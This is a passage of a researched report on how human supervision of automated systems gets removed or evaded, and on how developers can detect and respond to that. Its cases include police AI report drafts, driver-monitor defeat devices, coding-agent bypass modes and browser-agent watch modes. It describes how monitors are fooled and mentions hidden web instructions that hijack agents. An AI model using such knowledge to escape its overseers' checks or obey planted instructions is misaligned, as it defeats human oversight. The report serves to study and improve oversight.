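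Some departments also switched off the notice that AI had helped write a report. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) discusses a Mother Jones investigation of the practice. In an essay on FlaglerLive, the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson names Lafayette, Indiana, and Fort Collins, Colorado, as examples. Without the notice, prosecutors and defence lawyers may not know to look for AI mistakes.

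Supervisors probably can't tell from reading a police report whether AI helped write it. In a study that the ACLU describes, 92 senior officers, with an average of 22 years' experience approving reports, examined 80 reports, including 20 drafted with the AI tool Draft One. They did no better than chance at identifying the AI-assisted ones.

The officers nevertheless rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, by an amount that would move a typical report from the 50th to about the 36th percentile. The ACLU is too generous in taking this as a sign that experienced managers aren't fooled. The ratings measure how accurate the reports seemed, not whether they matched events. Accuracy was also one of five measures, with a p-value of 0.038. If the measures were independent and there were no real differences, at least one would show a difference this strong by chance about 18% of the time.

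The first police departments to use Draft One couldn't check afterwards whether officers had reviewed their drafts. EFF reported in 2025 that the program deleted the original draft, so nobody could compare it with the final report. An Axon product manager said the company did this on purpose to avoid "disclosure headaches" for its customers. EFF also found that a bug let officers get around the checks at least three times.

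California now requires police to keep the first draft for as long as the final report. Axon has added a setting for this, but it is off by default. Utah requires officers to certify that they checked the report, according to EFF's review of 2025, but that mostly adds another signature.

A department can also limit the damage from an unread draft. Draft One is off by default for felonies and arrests, which Police Magazine explains is so that officers can practise on easier reports first, but departments can change this setting. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, was stricter, allowing the program only for incidents without a criminal charge, according to EFF's guide to requesting police records. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, refuse all AI-drafted narratives, partly because they expect officers to miss small errors.

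### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have repeatedly filed documents that cite court decisions invented by a chatbot. A public database of such cases, kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, had several hundred entries by late 2025. Courts have fined lawyers, ordered them to pay costs, removed them from cases and sometimes suspended them, according to the University of Oxford (2025).

Most of these invented citations seem to result from negligence. Some people didn't know that a chatbot could invent a case, and others presumably meant to check but ran out of time. Filing an invented citation on purpose also gains little, because the opposing lawyer and the judge can look it up. A lawyer who knows the risk and files unchecked citations anyway has deliberately removed supervision, and so has a law firm that sets deadlines too short for checking.

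### What makes a review real

Many AI developers require human review of legal or medical output in their usage policies, but review achieves little if the reviewer doesn't have enough time. Someone can read a 400-word police report in about two minutes, but comparing it with a recording takes at least as long as playing the relevant part. Axon advertises that if eight officers each save an hour per shift, their department gains the equivalent of another eight-hour shift. If the department has already assigned those hours to patrols, officers can't use them to check drafts.

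Small time savings may therefore be a good sign. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a 90-day trial because it didn't save significant time, and a 2024 study by Adams and colleagues also found no savings. Part of the reason may be that officers were checking the drafts properly.

The reviewer also needs evidence that doesn't come from the system. A radiologist has the scan, and an officer remembers the incident and can usually watch the video. But according to Axon's guide, when a department creates a new type of user account, the default settings let those users see transcripts but not recordings. Unless an administrator changes this, they can check a draft they generate only against their memory and the transcript it was based on. If the transcription software misheard a word, comparing the draft with the transcript won't reveal the error.

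Reviewers must be free to disagree with the AI without being penalized. Axon's Draft One has a button for discarding a draft, followed by a short survey about the reason. Axon also gives departments figures on how many drafts each officer generates and uses, and suggests using them "to identify champions and target training". An officer who rejects many bad drafts could look like someone who needs more training. Agreeing with the AI is easier in any workplace where people have to explain only their disagreements.

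Finally, someone has to record how often reviewers disagree. As with approval prompts, a low rate alone doesn't show whether they are careless. If they follow the system automatically, it is in effect making the decision, which is roughly how the EU's Court of Justice treated credit scores in its SCHUFA judgment. To find out, an organisation also needs to know how often the system is wrong:

catch rate ≤ share of drafts corrected ÷ share of drafts with errors

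If an audit finds serious errors in 5% of first drafts, and officers correct serious errors in only 1% of drafts, they catch at most 20% of the seriously flawed drafts. A high rate of editing is much weaker evidence that review works, because officers may be changing the style and leaving the errors.

Recent studies provide more evidence on how many errors reviewers catch than on these working conditions. The physicians who missed most of the planted errors in AI-drafted messages were taking part in an experiment, and the study of 92 officers didn't measure how long they took or how often they would have sent a report back.

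A large department could measure its own catch rate. The Palm Beach sheriff's office found more than 3,000 reports written with Draft One between December 2024 and March 2025. If 5% of first drafts contain a serious error, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 50 such drafts, enough for a rough estimate. About three quarters of US law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, so most departments would have to pool their results.

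## How developers can detect that supervision is missing

A developer with many customers could pool their records more easily than the customers could, but these records rarely show directly that nobody was supervising. A driver with a working defeat device produces much the same data as an attentive one, and a doctor who leaves a draft open over lunch may seem to have studied it. The developer has to look for signs that are more common when supervision is missing and estimate how often those signs are wrong.

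### Signs of an absent or inattentive driver

A person's pull on a steering wheel varies, while an object's pull tends to be constant. Jalopnik's *Teslas Can Now Reportedly Detect Cheat Devices That Allow Hands-Free Driving* speculates that Tesla's software probably used this difference when it began to detect steering-wheel weights in late 2022. Tesla North's *Here’s Tesla’s New Alert Punishing Autopilot Defeat Devices* (2022) quotes the new warning, "Hands-on defeat device detected".

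Developers can also check whether sensors contradict each other, as when the steering wheel registers a hand but the camera finds nobody in the seat. The original text of UN Regulation No 171, available on EUR-Lex, requires cars with driver assistance systems that need constant supervision to monitor both the driver's hands and the direction of the driver's eyes or head.

A single signal of supervision can be badly misleading. Fortune (2023), citing NHTSA's investigation, reported that drivers had their hands on the wheel in the final second before 37 of the 43 Tesla crashes with detailed data, and interpreted this as a sign of inattention. Some of those drivers may have grabbed the wheel when they saw the crash coming, but a monitor that checked only for hands would have recorded all 37 as supervising in that second.

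A car can easily detect that its camera is blocked, but it can't easily tell why, because a sticker and a smear of dirt both leave the software without a picture. The car can respond without knowing the cause. Under the UN regulation, a car that temporarily can't tell where the driver is looking must stay in its lane. Teslarati reports that newer Teslas end assisted driving if someone blocks the radar that senses whether anyone is in the car. Tesla's treatment of a blocked camera has been less reassuring. In *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), NHTSA told Tesla that the agency's preliminary tests with the camera obscured had found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the December 2023 recall.

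The last sign is a driver who doesn't react to anything. An attentive driver glances at a merging lorry or touches the accelerator when the car hesitates. The UN regulation requires manufacturers to have some way of judging whether a driver is still engaged after a long period without input. This sign becomes less useful as the system improves, because a car that rarely hesitates gives even an attentive driver little to do. Older fatigue monitors have a similar problem. TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring* explains that many of them look for signs of tiredness in the driver's steering, often together with journey length and time of day, but when the car steers itself there is little of the driver's steering to analyse.

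### What coding agents and professional tools record

For a coding agent, the most useful record is the permission mode. If a session ran in bypass mode, the developer can tell directly that the approval prompts were off, but not whether this was dangerous, because the agent may have been working in a container. The record also has to show whether a person or a classifier gave each approval. Otherwise, a user who leaves everything to auto mode will appear to be supervising closely.

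Approval times are harder to interpret. Someone who reads four words a second needs ten seconds to read a 40-word command, so a user who approves it after one second hasn't read it all. But a programmer can recognise a familiar test command at a glance. Developers have stronger evidence that supervision is missing when a user approves long, unfamiliar commands as quickly as routine ones. A slow approval is weak evidence that the user read the command, since they may have been away from the computer.

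Long runs and heavy use can show that nobody was watching. One person can't supervise an agent for 30 hours without a break, and nobody can follow hundreds of agents at once. But the developer may have designed the product to work this way. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code can schedule its own future work, run unattended in the cloud and delegate to as many as a thousand copies of itself. Heavy use is also normal. Anthropic puts the average at 20 hours per user per week. A developer who treated every long run as misuse would wrongly flag customers who were using the product as designed.

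Knowing how much supervision a task normally needs would help developers notice when it is missing. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a test in which an agent first attempts a task alone, and a user then becomes more involved in each round until the agent succeeds. The log of the user's involvement determines the agent's level of autonomy. Developers could use such results as a baseline. If an agent usually needs two corrections to finish a kind of task, and one customer's agents do thousands of these tasks without any, either that customer has found a better method or nobody is checking the work.

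For professional tools, the equivalent records are how long people spend on each draft and how often they change or reject it. A doctor who signs a two-page summary after four seconds hasn't read it. Anthropic notes that software is easier to test than work in law, medicine or finance, where checking what an agent has done may take considerable effort. Very short review times are therefore more worrying in those fields than in programming, where automated tests may have done much of the checking.

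A reviewer who accepts every draft may not be checking them, but developers can suspect this only after many drafts. Suppose careful reviewers reject 4% of the drafts in a shared pool. A careful reviewer then has a 13% chance of accepting 50 in a row (0.96⁵⁰), so a run of that length is weak evidence that supervision is missing. The chance of accepting 200 in a row is about one in 3,500. These figures assume that the tool assigns drafts at random, since someone who gets only the simple cases may be right to accept them all.

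Comparing colleagues with each other doesn't help if the whole department has stopped reviewing drafts, because no one will stand out. Developers can compare that department with their other customers, but they see only the edits people make in their own software. Doctors who paste each draft into the hospital's record system and correct it there will appear to have accepted every draft unchanged.

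### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector can raise mostly false flags if the thing it looks for is rare. In an invented example, drivers take a million trips and defeat the monitor on 0.5% of them, or 5,000. A detector flags 90% of those trips (4,500) but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 995,000 (9,950), so only 31% of its flags are right.

The developer could require two checks to agree before it flags a drive. If the second check is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, both will flag 81% of the defeated drives (0.9 × 0.9) but only 0.01% of the others (0.01 × 0.01).

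| Rule (invented figures) | Defeated drives flagged | Other drives flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 4,500 of 5,000 | 9,950 | 31% |
| Two independent checks agree | 4,050 of 5,000 | About 100 | 98% |
| Two checks with a shared weakness agree | 4,050 of 5,000 | About 5,000 | 45% |

The second rule makes nearly every flag correct but misses 950 defeated drives instead of 500.

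The last row covers checks that aren't independent. Suppose both use the cabin camera, and sunglasses or a camera fault cause half of each check's false alarms. Both checks then give these false alarms on the same drives, so the second check repeats the first one's mistake about 5,000 times. More than half of the flags are wrong, although each check is as accurate as before.

Sunglasses don't affect a check that uses the steering wheel. But when the driver wears them, a Tesla can be left relying on that check alone, which loses the benefit of having two sensors. This may be less of a problem now, since Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD attention monitoring system also checks for handheld devices* reports that an update in September 2024 added support for sunglasses.

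The same arithmetic has delayed a real safety measure. Congress told NHTSA to require technology in new cars that detects drunk drivers and stops or limits the car. NHTSA explains in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) that Americans make about 227 billion trips a year, so even a detector with 99.9% accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of mistakes. That range seems low, because one mistake per 1,000 trips would be 227 million mistakes. NHTSA also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020. If the detector were 99.9% accurate for both drunk and sober drivers, it would correctly flag about 127 million trips and wrongly flag about 227 million, so only 36% of its flags would be right.

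How much a false alarm matters depends on how the car responds. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation that tests cars, considers mistakes by today's attention monitors relatively mild, because the car might only sound a warning or briefly stop assisting. A developer can reasonably use a detector that is right 31% of the time to trigger a chime, but not to accuse a customer of cheating.

Tesla acknowledges in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* that its monitor may warn attentive drivers and miss drivers who are inattentive or misusing the system. Not Tesla App's *Tesla Reduces FSD Beta 'Jail' Sentence* reports that some owners have complained that their cars detected a steering-wheel weight when they weren't using one. An owner who was using one might make the same complaint, but the calculation suggests that many such complaints could be true.

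Developers can distinguish cheating from false alarms more reliably by looking at many drives by the same person. With a false alarm rate of 1%, an honest driver has about one chance in 300 of getting five or more flags in 100 drives, while someone who uses a defeat device every time would get about 90. In a fleet with a million honest drivers, however, more than 3,000 would still get at least five flags by chance. Looking at many drives also doesn't protect honest drivers if the cause of the false alarms is permanent. For example, a driver who wears the same dark sunglasses every day may look like someone who regularly uses a defeat device.

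Evaluating a driver monitor therefore requires knowing how often it wrongly flags attentive drivers as well as how often it detects inattentive ones. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, gets this information from manufacturers, and its *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) has sections for both kinds of data.

### What a developer can't see through its API

An AI developer sees much more of what happens in its own product than in products other companies build on its models. Those companies send requests through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. Anthropic, for example, can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, including the user's interruptions, but it can't reliably tell which API requests belong to the same session.

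Suppose a travel company's AI agent finds a flight, asks an employee to approve the price, and then books it. The model's developer may receive the search and the booking as separate requests. If the employee approves the price in the travel company's own software, the developer never sees the approval, so the booking looks the same as one that nobody checked.

Anthropic tried to estimate how often people supervise AI agents. It took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message. Claude then classified each call from its context, including the customer's instructions and the conversation so far. About 73% of the calls appeared to involve a human in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to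 a customer.

Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes counted people who weren't steering the agent, such as someone whose message the agent was moderating. But the bounds apply only to involvement visible in the requests. Nobody outside the customers' companies can tell how much the figures would rise if they included any review that happens elsewhere.

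The two main figures also don't show how many irreversible actions went ahead unsupervised. About 8,000 actions in the sample (0.8%) appeared irreversible, and about 270,000 calls had no apparent human involvement, so the overlap could be anything from none to all 8,000. Some of those actions may not have been real, since Anthropic can't tell whether a financial trade took place or was part of a test. A human "in the loop" may also approve everything without reading it, so the 73% of calls that seemed to have one doesn't measure how often a human would catch a problem.

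Long tasks count more heavily because the study sampled individual actions. An agent that edits files 500 times has 500 chances to appear in the sample, while one that sends a single payment has one. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. The study is therefore a poor guide to supervision in, say, a small clinic.

Developers can get around the API's limits by examining the customer's program. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy by inspecting the code that controls it, without running that code. An inspector could see whether the agent has to wait for approval before it sends a payment. This requires the customer's cooperation, and the code can't show whether the person who approves payments reads them.

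### Complaints, videos and crash reports

Developers also learn about missing supervision from other people. Lambert reports that the woman who filmed the apparently sleeping Tesla driver in British Columbia called the police, who later told her they had the licence plate and would find him. A manufacturer given the time, place and plate could look for that drive in its records, and might learn whether the assistance was on and what the monitor had detected.

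Complaints are less representative, because drivers have reason to report false alarms but also to hide that they have defeated the monitor. Online shops are a better place to look for ways of defeating it, because a manufacturer can buy the devices they sell and test its own monitor against them without customer data.

Crash reports come too late to help the people involved, but they can reveal a pattern of misuse. In its investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. The agency later asked Tesla to list every source it uses to learn of crashes and to explain whether each one notifies Tesla or Tesla has to search it. A company that waits for notifications will miss crashes that nobody reports. But a developer may prefer not to search, because knowing about misuse can increase its responsibility.

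The UN regulation leaves a similar gap. Manufacturers must report to the authorities at least once a year, and their reports must include how often a car had to respond to a driver who had become unavailable, but not suspected defeat devices. A driver who completely fools the monitor never triggers that response, so more successful cheating could make the annual figures look better.

Incident reports about coding agents can lack the most relevant detail, such as the approval mode in the PocketOS case. The agent's developer might be able to look it up.

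### Cabin cameras, usage logs and privacy

Detecting missing supervision requires developers to collect information that many users would rather keep private. A camera used to check whether the driver is awake may also film a passenger or a private argument. A coding agent's logs may contain a company's unreleased software, and a clinical tool's logs may contain patients' medical histories.

Drivers have good reason to be suspicious. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* describes carmakers that collected and sold driving data without their customers' knowledge or permission, which raised some drivers' insurance premiums. Owners who refuse to share data may lose features they have paid for, sometimes including driver assistance. Malwarebytes' *Your next car could be watching your face* reports that an EU monitoring requirement took effect on 7 July 2026, so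 European buyers cannot avoid monitoring by choosing a different new car.

Justin Brookman, who directs privacy and technology policy at Consumer Reports, supports attention monitoring but wants the sensors to collect only what they need and to work entirely within the car. He worries that drivers who don't trust the monitors will try to defeat them or avoid cars that have them, in which case poor privacy protection would make supervision worse.

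Tesla's manual describes a system close to what Brookman wants. According to Tesla's *Cabin Camera*, images stay in the car unless the owner turns on data sharing. With sharing on, the car sends Tesla short clips after a safety-critical event such as a collision, without linking them to the vehicle's identification number. In China, the images don't go to Tesla at all.

This protects drivers but makes misuse harder to investigate. If the software flags a driver who has sharing turned off, Tesla has no picture showing whether the cause was a doll or a pair of sunglasses. The car could still send the software's conclusion without the picture. NHTSA asked Tesla for this kind of data in 2024, including how many times each car had recorded a driver as inattentive and on which dates. Such records are less intrusive than video, but insurers would probably want them, so drivers also need limits on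 how a manufacturer may use them.

Brookman's strictest demand is that the sensors send nothing back to the manufacturer, which would make it hard to measure misuse across a fleet. For its annual reports under the UN regulation, for example, the manufacturer must know how often drivers stopped responding. It could collect those totals without recording which drivers were involved.

European regulators expect companies to justify such cameras but haven't banned them. Anu Talus, then chair of the European Data Protection Board, wrote in a 2025 letter to a member of the European Parliament that organisations using in-car cameras should evaluate the risks and be open with the people they film (*Response to your Inquiry Regarding the Data Protection Assessment*).

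The objection is stronger when the driver is an employee, who can't easily refuse and whose employer may see the recordings. France's data protection authority allows AI cameras that monitor lorry drivers for tiredness only if the intrusion is justified and proportionate, according to Ashurst's *The French Data Protection Authority publishes recommendations*. Checking where a driver is looking doesn't require audio recording, and the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, advises companies in *Surveillance in vehicles* to leave it off by default.

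A developer can use usage logs to study groups instead of individuals. In Anthropic's study, Claude classified the tool calls, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data. The analysis also excluded any group of similar actions that came from too few customers. This protects those customers, but a dangerous practice at only two or three companies would not appear in the results.

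Studying groups of users can show how common a practice is, but a developer that wants to stop a particular user needs a record linked to that user. For a coding agent, the permission mode and the times of approvals might be enough, and neither reveals the user's code.

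## Warnings, lockouts, bans and contract terms

A developer that suspects nobody is supervising its AI can respond with anything from an on-screen message to withdrawing the feature from every customer. Harsher responses deter more misuse but do more damage when the suspicion is wrong.

| Response | Usual trigger | Cost to users who did nothing wrong | How users adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | A short time without a sign of attention | A brief distraction, perhaps many times a day | They learn the timing and respond just in time |
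| Escalating alarm | No response to the reminder | Noise, and possibly a startled swerve | They respond to the reminder sooner |
| Lockout for the trip | No response to the alarm | No assistance for the rest of the trip, sometimes after slowing down in traffic | They try to switch the system back on |
| Suspension of the feature | Several lockouts or similar offences | Days without something they paid for | They behave better, or buy a defeat device |
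| Exclusion of the user | Repeated or deliberate cheating | Permanent loss of the feature | They open a new account or change products |
| Withdrawal from everyone | Misuse too common or dangerous to handle user by user | Every careful user loses the feature | They switch to a competitor or refuse the update |

Researchers have observed the first three adaptations in drivers. The other three are plausible but largely untested.

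Detectors produce many false alarms, which is a good reason to start with a mild response. In the earlier invented example, 69 of every 100 flags were wrong. If each flag triggers a three-second reminder, innocent drivers lose about three and a half minutes in total, compared with 69 weeks if each flag triggers a week's suspension.

### How drivers learn the timing of reminders

The most detailed evidence on reminders comes from *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), a study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It is based on recordings of 14 people who each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had used partial automation before, and all had about 90 minutes of training. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 alerts, or about one every three miles.

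These cars monitored the driver's attention only through the steering wheel. If the driver didn't move it for a while, the screen showed a grey icon, a flashing blue light and a request to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver still didn't respond, usually for about 15 seconds, the car sounded a tone and then two more. Finally, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The car sometimes skipped a stage.

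Drivers quickly learned the sequence. Between the first and fourth weeks, the estimated rate of alerts that ended at the silent first stage rose 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of escalated alerts fell 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5.

By the fourth week, drivers were avoiding the loud, escalated alerts but spending no less time under alert. Multiplying the study's rates by its average durations gives about 970 seconds of alerts per 1,000 miles in the first week and about 1,040 in the fourth. A developer that counted only the escalated alerts would wrongly conclude that misuse had fallen by almost two thirds.

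Drivers also took their hands off the wheel more often. In the first week, they had at least one hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of alerts, but by the fourth week this had fallen to 43%. Given the alert rates, alerts to drivers with both hands off rose from roughly 50 to 190 per 1,000 miles. The calculation is approximate because the researchers couldn't see the driver's hands in every recording.

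At first, most reminders went to people who were holding or touching the wheel but not moving it enough for the sensor. Drivers have little reason to keep their hands on the wheel if they get reminders either way. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) that people trained to think attention means nudging the wheel will do exactly that. Some participants nudged it with a knee.

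The study can't show whether all this made driving more dangerous. Several short lapses may be safer than one long one, since crash risk grows the longer a driver looks away. But IIHS notes that lapses can become so frequent that the attentive moments between them have little value. The study also had no comparison group without reminders, so drivers might have become even less attentive without them. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier study of Volvo's Pilot Assist, in which drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start.

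A later study of 29 Volvo drivers found no clear benefit from improved reminders. Drivers with the older software became more distracted during the month. Those with the newer reminders didn't, but they were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. The researchers had started recruiting people who drove more on motorways, so they couldn't attribute the difference to the software.

### What lockouts do

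The 14 Tesla drivers in the study by Mueller and colleagues triggered 16 lockouts in a month, with nine in the first week, then four, two and one. This decline is weak evidence that lockouts deter drivers, because it mostly reflects how one person learned. That driver triggered 12 of the lockouts, and ten drivers triggered none.

Some drivers may not have understood the penalty. Three of the four who were locked out tried to turn Autopilot back on during the same trip, in two cases within two seconds. In eight of the nine lockouts where the researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was on the wheel when the first alert began. Those drivers may have been too distracted to notice the alerts or thought they were already complying with them.

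Lockouts appear to be fairly common outside the study too. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports that around 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users had at some point found that the system switched off and wouldn't restart. Some had confused a temporary suspension, perhaps for an unrelated reason, with a lockout. Drivers who don't know why the system stopped can't learn much from a lockout.

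Mueller and colleagues suggest that cars could respond faster to drivers who repeatedly stop paying attention, without becoming stricter with careful ones. The idea is sensible but needs a better sensor than the one in the study, because a car that counted past alerts would also become stricter with people who held the wheel lightly.

### Tesla's recall and the inquiry into whether it worked

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", as it wrote in the recall report that NHTSA published. According to Electrek (2024), Tesla disagreed with the agency's findings but agreed to add more warnings.

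The recall was a software update. Tesla enlarged the warnings on some models and moved them closer to the driver's line of sight. It increased monitoring just after a driver turned Autopilot on, and made the attention requirements stricter near traffic lights and stop signs away from motorways. It also began suspending drivers from using Autopilot for a week if their inattention had forced the system to disengage three or five times, depending on whether a cabin camera was available.

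The fifth part dealt with drivers who didn't realise they had turned off automatic steering while cruise control kept running. Tesla added a setting that switches off both together, so that the car slows down and the driver notices. But the setting was off by default on cars that received the update, and NHTSA found that a driver could change it while driving.

NHTSA began to review the recall on 25 April 2024, less than five months after Tesla announced it. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes after the update, the optional setting and preliminary test results. With the camera covered, the tests found no difference between the old and updated software in when the warnings began. The agency also wanted to know why Tesla had made other, apparently related changes outside the recall.

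By then, NHTSA had identified 20 crashes of updated cars. In nine, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Six involved a loss of grip, and in five the driver had apparently overridden the steering by accident. The update didn't eliminate these crashes, but it's unclear whether it reduced them. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three kinds in the year or so before September 2023, or about 18 a month, so 20 in four and a half months looks like an improvement. However, many cars didn't have the update for that whole period, and some reports of recent crashes may not have arrived yet. A fair comparison requires the number of miles driven with Autopilot before and after the update, which NHTSA asked Tesla to provide.

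Phil Koopman was harsher, telling Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy" and that other carmakers would copy it if NHTSA didn't respond forcefully. The optional setting supports his view, but the suspension does not, because losing Autopilot for a week is a much stronger measure than a larger font.

Researchers could use the records of strikes and suspensions that NHTSA requested from Tesla to test whether suspensions work, by comparing suspended drivers with similar drivers who stopped one strike short of a suspension. Simply comparing drivers before and after a suspension would be misleading, because people are suspended after an unusually bad period and many would improve anyway.

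RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, an unofficial copy of the agency's list, still showed the inquiry as open in spring 2026, two years after it began. Its findings will have little bearing on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), because NHTSA excluded that software from its definition of the system under review. NHTSA is separately investigating how Full Self-Driving (Supervised) performs in poor visibility.

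NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 recalled cars, almost 99%, had received the remedy, so Tesla could have used the same kind of update to withdraw Autopilot from nearly everyone. Whether that would have saved lives depends on whether the same people drive more safely with Autopilot or without it. Mueller and colleagues describe partial automation as a convenience and say researchers still need to assess its net effect on safety, so careful drivers might have lost more comfort than protection.

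### Rules in Europe and China

In the United States, NHTSA acted on Autopilot after it had been on the road for years, while countries that apply UN vehicle regulations check a system before carmakers can sell it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance that needs constant supervision, took effect in September 2024.

The regulation requires manufacturers to do more than remind the driver, and its sequence is much like Tesla's. The car first prompts the driver to hold the wheel or look at the road, then makes the prompt more urgent. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car treats them as unavailable and brings itself to a stop. After prolonged inattention, it must also keep the system off for at least the rest of the trip.

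Rules on keeping hands on the wheel are becoming more permissive. In January 2026, according to ETSC, a UN working party endorsed changes that would let cars overtake on motorways without the driver's confirmation or hands on the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists an amendment, proposed in April, that would let cars omit the prompt to hold the wheel at up to 130 km/h on motorways and similar roads. The related *Proposal for a 02 series of amendments* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) would strengthen monitoring of disengaged drivers in return.

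The car then relies almost entirely on eye monitoring to check that the driver is paying attention. ETSC's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a 2006 study in which looking away from the road for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. At 130 km/h, a car travels 72 metres in two seconds. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but warned that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

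The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026. Owners have to complete a tutorial and a quiz before they can use it. EVXL's *Tesla FSD Safety Math Draws Senate Demand for NHTSA Review* (2026) reports that Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium have based their own approvals on the Dutch one.

A quiz takes careful drivers a few minutes, once, so it is one of the least burdensome measures available. It can correct drivers who mistakenly believe the car drives itself. It probably does little to stop people who remove supervision deliberately, because they already know the rule. It also doesn't prevent gradual complacency, since the drivers in the IIHS study had far more training than a quiz provides and still took their hands off the wheel more each week.

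China has chosen a mandatory national standard for Level 2 systems. The draft its industry ministry published in September 2025 requires cars to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes, and to block the system for a time if the driver keeps ignoring warnings. The UN regulation also requires a lockout. A legal requirement helps manufacturers commercially, because a company that introduces a strict lockout on its own may lose impatient customers to a competitor without one.

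### Modified software and comma.ai

These rules rely on the manufacturer controlling the software. The American company comma.ai sells a device that adds driver assistance to many existing cars. The device runs openpilot, whose code is public, so anyone can modify it and share their version with other owners.

comma.ai allows modified versions but forbids their developers to disable or weaken driver monitoring. If they do, it threatens to ban both them and their users from its servers. This is exclusion of the user, the fifth response in the table, but a weak form of it. The software runs on the device in the car and can keep steering without the servers. The banned driver loses online services, such as access to recorded drives, and keeps the dangerous feature.

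The ban can also affect people who did nothing wrong. An owner might install a modified version because it supports their car better, without knowing that its author had also relaxed the monitoring. Once comma.ai cuts off a device, the company no longer receives data that might show how the owner drives.

The policy may still have a considerable effect on developers. Someone who maintains a popular version wouldn't want thousands of users to lose their accounts over one change, so it makes sense for comma.ai to threaten the users along with the developer. A determined individual can ignore the threat, but has to give up a well-maintained version that other people test.

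### Browser agents that wait for the user

AI agents that use websites can pause much more safely than a car can. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that clicked and typed in a web browser on the user's behalf. On some sensitive sites, such as email, Operator had a "watch mode" that paused it if the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI kept the idea in ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator later that year. Its Atlas browser also paused on certain sites, such as bank sites, to make sure the user was watching.

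The check exists partly because a web page can contain hidden instructions meant to take control of the agent. A user who is watching might notice the agent start to forward private emails and stop it. But watch mode has the same weakness as a steering-wheel sensor. It relies on a sign that usually accompanies attention, so a user can leave the page open and look at a phone.

Pausing an agent when the user looks away can also interrupt good supervision. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier and opens the invoice in another window to check the amount. The agent may pause just when the user is supervising it most carefully. This does little harm because the payment waits, whereas a car that stopped in its lane whenever the driver looked away would cause accidents.

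People hand tasks to an agent largely so that they can do something else. Watch mode makes that impossible, which counts as a high incentive to bypass it under the German accident insurers' scoring method for machine guards. OpenAI limited this problem by applying watch mode only to some sites. A user who books restaurants and occasionally logs in to a bank has much less reason to bypass it than one who must watch every click.

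### Do stricter checks lead to more evasion?

Strict checks may lead people to cheat, and someone who cheats may supervise less than before. For example, a driver annoyed by constant reminders might buy a doll head to fool the monitor and then fall asleep, whereas with a gentler system he would have looked up now and then. If enough drivers did this, a stricter monitor would make driving more dangerous.

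How much cheating it would take to cancel the benefit of a stricter driver monitor depends on how much the monitor helps everyone else. In an invented example, 1% of drivers cheat and catch no errors, while the others catch 60%, so the overall catch rate is 59.4%. If a stricter monitor raised the honest drivers' catch rate to 80%, cheating would have to rise from 1% to about 26% of drivers to cancel the gain. But if the honest drivers already caught 95% of errors and the monitor raised this only to 97%, a rise in cheating to just over 3% would be enough.

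For cars, the evidence supports stricter monitoring, though nobody has counted how many drivers cheat. In AAA's tests, drivers who tried to avoid warnings still got them more than twice as often with a camera as with a steering-wheel sensor. The move from steering-wheel weights to doll heads shows that some people will respond to each improvement in monitoring with a new device to defeat it. It doesn't show that more people are doing this, and a rise from 1% to 26% of all drivers would be easy to notice.

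The objection is much stronger for coding agents, because users don't need a device or a trick. A programmer who gets tired of approval prompts can turn them all off with one setting, called bypass mode, and Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in it. More prompts could easily raise that share. Claude Code lets administrators disable bypass mode for all their staff, but programmers under pressure may then approve everything without reading it. Developers have had more success offering an alternative that requires less effort, such as auto mode.

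Strictness and annoyance are also separate. The steering-wheel sensor in the IIHS study let drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, yet repeatedly interrupted people who were holding it. A more accurate monitor could catch more inattention with fewer interruptions. According to Mueller and colleagues, many regular users find reminders only mildly annoying but strongly dislike lockouts. That dislike of lockouts gives drivers a reason to respond to reminders, but it also gives the most determined ones a reason to buy a defeat device.

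### Usage policies that require human review

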